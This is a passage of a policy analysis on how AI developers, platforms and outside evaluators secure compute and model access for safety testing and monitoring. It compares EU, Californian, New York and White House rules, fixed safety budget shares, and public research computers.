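The code also normally requires signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators and give them "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". At 200,000 tokens a minute, four weeks would be enough for five of the 3,000-run tests, though evaluators would also need some of that time to design and debug their tests. The code lists rate limits among the settings to adapt so that a test doesn't understate what a model can do.

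A separate measure, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers safety staff more broadly. It requires company boards to oversee the allocation of resources, including computing, to the people responsible for managing serious risks. The code also covers some of the unannounced changes discussed in the previous section. If a deliberate change to a model seriously undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, the developer must redo the assessment before releasing the change.

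The chapter covers only the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, the EU currently presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but can do so in another way.

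Enforcement therefore depends on the act. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can't fine a developer merely for breaking the code, but it must take the developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and also let the Commission restrict a model's access to the market. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on August 24. Developers of the most advanced models got more questions about their duties.

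The main weakness is the word "adequate". The code sets no minimum number of tokens or runs, and the 20 days are only an example. Under the code, evaluations should be rigorous and use large enough samples, so evaluators can argue for more tokens. Developers can also go without outside evaluators if they search early and find nobody qualified, which could happen often when groups like METR struggle to hire. The full assessment is due before a model goes on the market, so a model that a developer uses only internally may go a long time without one.

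The code also doesn't help a platform that rents a rival's model. It covers risks such as biological weapons and loss of control over a model, but it doesn't require Google to sell Meta any tokens for moderation.

### What American rules leave out

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework describing how they use outside assessors. With each new frontier model, they must also publicly report how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators or to give them computing power or access.

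It does, however, offer a way to make a voluntary promise binding. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer wrote a minimum computing budget for evaluation into its framework, breaking that promise would violate the law. The developer could still change the framework, but it would have to publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. The penalty is also small compared with the revenue a developer can earn by running its chips at full capacity, so bad publicity might be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

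New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An early draft would have required outside auditors, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law doesn't. Large developers will have to pay for the office that oversees them. Evaluation could be funded the same way, though this money is for the regulator. Companies that only use another developer's model through an API aren't covered, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law therefore doesn't require them to prepare for losing access to that model.

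In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that an outside auditor or evaluator would assess whether their safety controls work. The requirements Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* include no minimum for computing power, testing time or access to models. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. Those standards would be an obvious place to specify how much computing power, testing time and model access auditors get.

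### A fixed share for safety

In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed that developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's spending on research computing in the first half of 2026 would have been $3.2 billion, more than it spent on serving customers. No major developer is known to have adopted a share that large, and OpenAI promised its Superalignment team only 20%.

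Such a promise gives safety staff something to point to when managers turn down their requests. But a share means little until the developer defines both parts of the fraction. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of computing, of which 600 are for research. It uses 5 for safety research, 15 for testing and monitoring, and 40 for training its models to behave well:

| What counts as safety | Share of all computing | Share of research computing |
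|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Also testing and monitoring | 2% | 3.3% |
| Also training models to behave well | 6% | 10% |

The developer could truthfully report anything from 0.5% to 10%. It could also meet the target with old chips, or with chips that other teams may take back at any time.

An auditor could check records of which project used each chip and look closely at a random sample of jobs. The auditor would still have to decide whether an experiment was safety research, and researchers would have reason to describe their work in whatever way gets them chips. Staff might also run unnecessary jobs at the end of a quarter to reach a target for safety work.

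A share of compute is also the wrong measure for some safety work. Monitoring needs grow with use, so a developer could promise to monitor a certain percentage of its agents' tokens. For testing, it could promise a set number of runs before each release. A share makes more sense for research, where nobody can say in advance how much compute is enough. An auditor could also check how many of the researchers' compute requests managers refused and how long approved jobs waited, which is easier than judging what counts as safety work.

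### Public computers and closed models

Governments can build computers for researchers who can't afford to rent chips. Britain's Isambard-AI opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, about 5% of the number Google rents from SpaceX. Many kinds of researchers share it, though in 2023 the British government promised AISI priority access to its research computers. California has only planned a public cluster, called CalCompute. State law calls for a group of experts to deliver a framework for it by January 1, 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if the state provides money.

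These machines can run open-weight models, which is enough for a lot of research. They can't run Claude or GPT, because the developers don't release the weights. To use those models, a university with 5,000 GPUs still has to send its requests to Anthropic's or OpenAI's chips, under the same rate limits. The American pilot of a National AI Research Resource partly got around this in 2024 with donations. OpenAI offered it up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and AI's effects on society. That would buy about 66 of the 3,000-run tests, but only on models OpenAI chose to make available.

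Government testers therefore rely on agreements with developers as well as chips. CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that officials had renegotiated agreements from the Biden years. The EU is in a stronger position because it can fine developers that refuse to give the Commission access for an evaluation.

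A developer could also install a closed model on a government computer. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to do this at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientific and national security research. Evaluators with a similar arrangement wouldn't compete with customers for chips. But each extra copy of the weights could be stolen, so developers would probably accept this only at a few highly secure sites.

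### Which remedy suits whom

| Remedy | Platform renting a rival's model | Safety team inside a developer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum | Useful if the penalty is high enough | Useful if managers can't override it | Raises rate limits, but doesn't open unreleased models |
| Fallback model | Best protection | Works for monitoring | Can't replace the model under test |
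| EU code | No help | Requires resources, without a number | Requires time, access and resources |
| Fixed share | No help | Helps if an auditor checks it | Helps only if it covers outsiders |
| Public computers | Little help | Little help | Good for open models |

A platform should prepare the fallback model first, because it can do so without its supplier's cooperation. Even a good contract leaves the platform dependent on a competitor, and it would have to enforce the contract while harmful posts were getting through.

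A safety team can't sue its employer, so it needs rules that take effect without a manager's decision. One such rule is to pause agents that have no monitor, and another is to postpone a release until a minimum number of tests has finished. Under both rules, a shortage of computing for safety delays something the company wants.

Outside evaluators need a right to test the model more than they need chips or credits. Without that right, the developer can shorten the testing window or refuse access even when it has capacity to spare. The EU's code comes closest to such a right, but evaluators can't enforce it themselves. They have to persuade the AI Office to act, and by then the model may already be on the market.
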